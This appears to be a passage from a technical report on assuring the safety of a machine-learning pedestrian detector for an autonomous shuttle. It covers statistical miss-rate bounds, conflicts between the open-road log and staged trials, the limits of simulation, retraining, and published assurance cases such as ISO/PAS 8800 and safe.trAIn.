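An experiment by Burton and colleagues shows how a network can respond to differences between images that a tester might not consider. They trained a network on CityPersons and looked for internal features that responded mainly to the lower half of a pedestrian's body. In a test set of 383 images from Munich, they found ten features that were active in 80–85% of cases when the lower body was visible, but in only 5–25% when they masked it. A tester might include many partly hidden pedestrians without checking how many had hidden legs, even though hidden legs could greatly affect this network's performance. The experiment measured activity inside the network, so it does not show how many of the masked pedestrians the network would have missed.

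Ryan and McDermid propose examining the network to find where its operating domain differs from the human description. Engineers could then reduce the resulting risks elsewhere in the system, and retrain only if a gap was dangerous and they had no better remedy. Ryan and McDermid report no experiment and are unsure how feasible the proposal is. Somebody would have to translate a gap in the network's numerical representation into something a person could recognise on a street.

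The operator would still need a list of conditions written by people, because staff can check for fog or broken street lamps before a trip, but not for a pattern in the network's internal features. A more modest check is to take each miss, find recordings that the network represents in a similar way and look for what they have in common. If they all show people whose legs are hidden, the operator can add that condition to the list and test it.

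Standard measures of software testing, such as how much of the code the tests have run, don't solve this problem. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, point out that one randomly chosen input can run most of a neural network's code, so high code coverage does not show that the tests covered the relevant conditions.

An operator could divide the operating conditions into many small domains and test each one separately. This would make it easier to notice untested conditions, such as wet streets at dusk. But, as with a full factorial trial, it would take too many encounters to show that the detector meets the limit in every domain. The operator could instead use the small domains to look for gaps and unusual clusters of misses, and apply the statistical limit to larger groups of domains.

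### Common and difficult conditions

The open log supported the 1% limit only for clear days, with an upper bound of 0.48% if encounters are independent. With the earlier correction for clustering, the bound rises to about 0.9% at a correlation of 0.05 and exceeds 1% at a correlation of 0.07.

The log contains too few misses to tell these correlations apart, so even the best-supported part of the claim depends on an uncertain assumption. More clear-day trips would be an easy remedy, because 80% of encounters take place on clear days. With twice as many of these trips and the same observed miss rate, the bound would be about 0.7% even at the higher correlation.

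The objection to trials of difficult conditions is that they can cover only the difficulties somebody has thought of. Paterson and colleagues suggest asking experts which combinations of conditions have troubled human drivers or earlier automated vehicles, such as fog combined with a partly hidden sign in low light. That is a sensible start, but Ryan and McDermid warn against assuming that the scenes difficult for people are the same ones that are difficult for a network. The operator can also search for failures in the simulator and stage the most worrying ones with a dummy.

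A trial can also cover a difficult condition and show that the detector fails in it. The 12% miss rate for dark clothing on an unlit street is a rebutting defeater for the claim about unlit nights, unless very few pedestrians there wear dark clothes.

### When the log and the trial disagree

The open log appears to contradict the trial, because the detector missed none of the 40 pedestrians it encountered on unlit nights. As calculated earlier, the probability of that result is 0.6% at the trial's 12% miss rate but about 30% at a 3% miss rate, so the log and the trial may cover different populations.

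The operator should first check that both results concern the same version of the detector, the same deadline and the same scoring rules. Annotators can then note what the person in each of the 40 recordings wore. If ten wore dark clothing, a detector that misses 12% of such people would still find all ten 28% of the time, so the results would not necessarily conflict. If all 40 wore dark clothing, the operator would need another explanation. The staged street might have been unusually dark, or the dummy might be harder to detect than a person.

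The log may also omit people whom both the annotators and the detector missed. Three such people on unlit nights would raise the miss rate for those nights from zero to 7%.

Pooling the results would give a miss rate of 10%, which is not the rate for either population. Relying on the log alone would be worse, because it contains few encounters on unlit nights. Even the estimate of 3%, which reconciles the two results, is three times the operator's limit.

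According to *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, when new evidence contradicts an assurance argument, the operator can withdraw the system from service or restrict its operating conditions until a new argument accounts for the evidence. For example, the operator could keep the shuttle off unlit streets after dark. The claim would then cover only clear days, rainy days and lit nights.

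Narrowing the claim removes the condition in which the detector is known to fail, but adds no evidence about the other conditions. The log contains one miss in 240 encounters on rainy days and one in 120 on lit nights. With one miss, the operator needs about 470 independent encounters in a condition to support the 1% limit. On the restricted route, collecting that many on lit nights would require logging roughly 7,700 encounters of all kinds, or more than 190 trips. The operator should plan this as a new test instead of adding to the old log until the result passes.

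The restriction also has to work in practice. If a street's lamps fail, the shuttle or its staff must notice and either stop the service or change the route.

### Using simulation beyond the paired tests

For the operator's claim, the rate of false confidence (the share of simulated passes that were misses in reality) matters more than the overall agreement between simulation and reality. On lit streets, this happened in one of the 193 simulated passes, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 2.4% on the rate.

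Suppose the detector then found every pedestrian in a million further simulated encounters on similar streets. The operator could conclude only that the detector's real miss rate on such streets was probably below 2.4%, which would not show that it meets a 1% limit. The paired encounters were deliberately demanding, so false confidence may be less common on an ordinary lit street, but the operator would need more real tests to show this.

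Simulation can still support a weaker claim about lit streets. The operator could simulate the same pedestrians at every crossing and bus stop on the route and compare the results. If the detector did much worse at one bus stop, the operator could stage real encounters there. If no place stood out, the operator would have some reason to think the streets in the real tests were not unusually easy. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* notes that synthetic data can reduce labelling errors, but that developers then need an additional argument that the data's realism and mix of cases match actual use.

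It is harder to decide which untested conditions lie within the validated range. The range has to cover combinations of factors as well as each factor alone, because factors can combine to cause effects such as the headlight reflections on wet, unlit streets described earlier.

Burton and colleagues note that the size and distribution of the data in ordinary test sets limit the performance that developers can claim, and that such tests do not focus on particular causes of failure. An operator who knows why the detector fails is better able to extend the results. If low contrast causes most misses, for example, the operator can measure the contrast between pedestrians and their background on other streets. A street with lower contrast than any paired test lies outside the validated range, even if its lighting and weather labels match those of the tests. The operator may have identified the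 wrong cause, so they should test the prediction on some streets not used in the analysis.

If a condition falls outside the range, the operator has to test it with real sensors or leave it out of the claim.

### The version in service

Compressing a network to fit the vehicle's computer can change its behaviour. In Paterson and colleagues' stop-sign example, the vehicle needs a lighter software library that stores the network's weights less precisely, so they rerun the verification on the hardware that the vehicle will use. The shuttle operator could do the same with stored recordings and compare the results for each encounter.

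Fixing a fault also makes the existing evidence out of date. If engineers retrain the detector because of the 24 misses, the open log, the staged trial and the paired tests all describe the previous version. The engineers can update some of this evidence by replaying stored recordings through the new version. If they add a thermal camera instead, the operator has to collect new data, because the old recordings contain no thermal images.

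Bloomfield and colleagues expect developers to repeat earlier tests after retraining and check that performance has not declined. They also suggest introducing a change on a few vehicles first, since its full effects may be hard to predict. In their example, doubt about whether the new tests are sufficient stays in the safety case as an undercutting defeater, because the available evidence may not remove it. Keeping the doubt there is more honest than deleting it as soon as somebody has run a test. The operator could also record the version, camera position and computer used for each result, so that a reviewer can see what a change has affected.

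### Conditions that nobody listed

The open log can provide an upper bound on the share of encounters that involve unlisted conditions. If annotators found no such conditions in 2,000 independent encounters, the 95% upper bound would be 0.15%, or about 0.44% with the earlier correction for clustering. At the corrected bound, a shuttle with 100,000 encounters a year might meet up to 440 pedestrians a year in conditions that nobody had listed. The bound also depends on annotators recognising unlisted conditions, and it does not measure how many of those pedestrians the detector would miss.

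The operator could add an out-of-distribution detector, which is software that flags inputs unlike the training data. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* identifies several weaknesses in relying on this. Developers have to define "unlike", which is difficult if they cannot fully describe the normal inputs. Unusual inputs are rare, so there are few real examples to test the software on. Developers also have to show that unusual inputs are a significant cause of errors, since the pedestrian detector may miss people in scenes that look ordinary. An out-of-distribution detector can also cause misses, as SMIRK's safety cage did when it rejected images of the construction worker.

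The paper suggests giving the system the simpler task of detecting every obstacle, human or not, which can reduce the dependence on recognising unusual people. If a lidar detects something solid in the shuttle's path, the shuttle could stop without classifying it as a person in a dinosaur costume or a rubbish bin. This would probably cause more unnecessary stops, and it would not help the shuttle predict that a person at the kerb is about to cross. At 20 km/h, however, stopping for an unidentified object may be an acceptable precaution.

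Monitoring also has to detect hazards missing from the original safety analysis. Paterson and colleagues distinguish online monitoring, which checks performance during operation, from offline monitoring, which reviews whether the safety requirements are still suitable. They describe a decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose use revealed a new hazard. The system could correctly classify a sample as positive but mark too little of the affected tissue. A monitor that checked only the positive or negative result would have recorded this as a success. The discovery led to a re-evaluation of the hazard analysis.

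For the shuttle, a comparable problem might be a detector that reports every pedestrian in time but places some of them on the pavement when they are in the road. The miss rate would look excellent despite these errors, so the operator should also investigate sudden braking, near misses and complaints. Such monitoring may reveal a false premise only after someone has been in danger, so it can help correct the argument during service but cannot replace evidence collected beforehand.

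### Two published examples

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, shows how a developer might combine real and synthetic images in one argument. ISO/PAS 8800 is an international specification for the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Hawkins, one of the creators of AMLAS, applies the specification to the stop-sign detector used as an example in AMLAS.

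The data set contains about 52,000 images from German roads, although the vehicle is meant for Britain. The developers remove signs that British roads do not have. They accept images from a different camera because it performs comparably and has the same resolution. There are too few images of heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones. They use simple mathematical models to produce fog, and generative AI to produce rain and glare. They inspect a random sample of the AI-generated images to check that they are relevant and accurate.

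The verification set also includes synthetic images where real examples of extreme or difficult conditions are unavailable. In a test with artificial haze, the chosen network met the required mean average precision of 0.9 up to a haze setting of 0.5. If that is not enough, the developers can revise the requirements to limit the vehicle's operation to a certain level of fog.

The use case does not establish how the haze setting relates to real fog. A setting of 0.5 describes how strongly a program altered an image, whereas drivers and weather stations measure fog by how far somebody can see. To turn the result into an operating limit, the developers would have to photograph signs in real fog, or in a fog chamber, and find the visibility at which the detector's accuracy falls below the requirement. If the same generative model supplies rain for both training and verification, the network may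 also learn to cope with that model's rain instead of real rain.

Hawkins presents the work as a single iteration and does not cover every requirement in the specification. The example ends with verification of the component, but under ISO/PAS 8800 developers must also test the integrated system and confirm that it meets its safety requirements in the vehicle. The use case therefore shows how synthetic evidence can fit into an assurance case, but does not establish that the resulting detector would be safe in fog in Britain.

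The German project safe.trAIn tried to build a safety case for obstacle detection on a driverless regional train. According to Thomas and Conrad, the project considered a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate, the same as the shuttle's limit. Its argument combined testing on real and simulated data with suitable development processes, redundancy, an understanding of what causes the system's behaviour, and monitoring in operation.

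*Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes how the project organised the evidence, starting with a list of 22 concerns about artificial intelligence, such as inaccurate labels, weak robustness and differences between synthetic and real data. Engineers broke each relevant concern down into specific requirements, chose a test or other measure for each one, and set a threshold where possible. Experts had to set many of the thresholds by judgement, because it was not always clear how a weakness would affect the safety of the whole train. This method makes it harder to overlook a known problem, but Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that such lists may be incomplete.

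To address problems with operational data, the project proposed tests on dedicated tracks or in shadow mode, where the detector runs during normal service without controlling the train. Shadow mode would also suit the shuttle, because the operator could collect results from open testing before anyone relies on the detector. A human driver would remain responsible for stopping, and the operator could compare the detector's reports with independently checked recordings.

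The project found suitable methods for many of its concerns, but did not address uncertainty in the network's predictions. It also could not show that it had adequately dealt with unreliable performance in rare cases or changes in the data over time, or that it had closed the gap between synthetic and real data. Zeller and Schnitzer found methods for measuring the gap and a theoretical argument for managing it, but knew of no publication that had demonstrated a sufficient solution.
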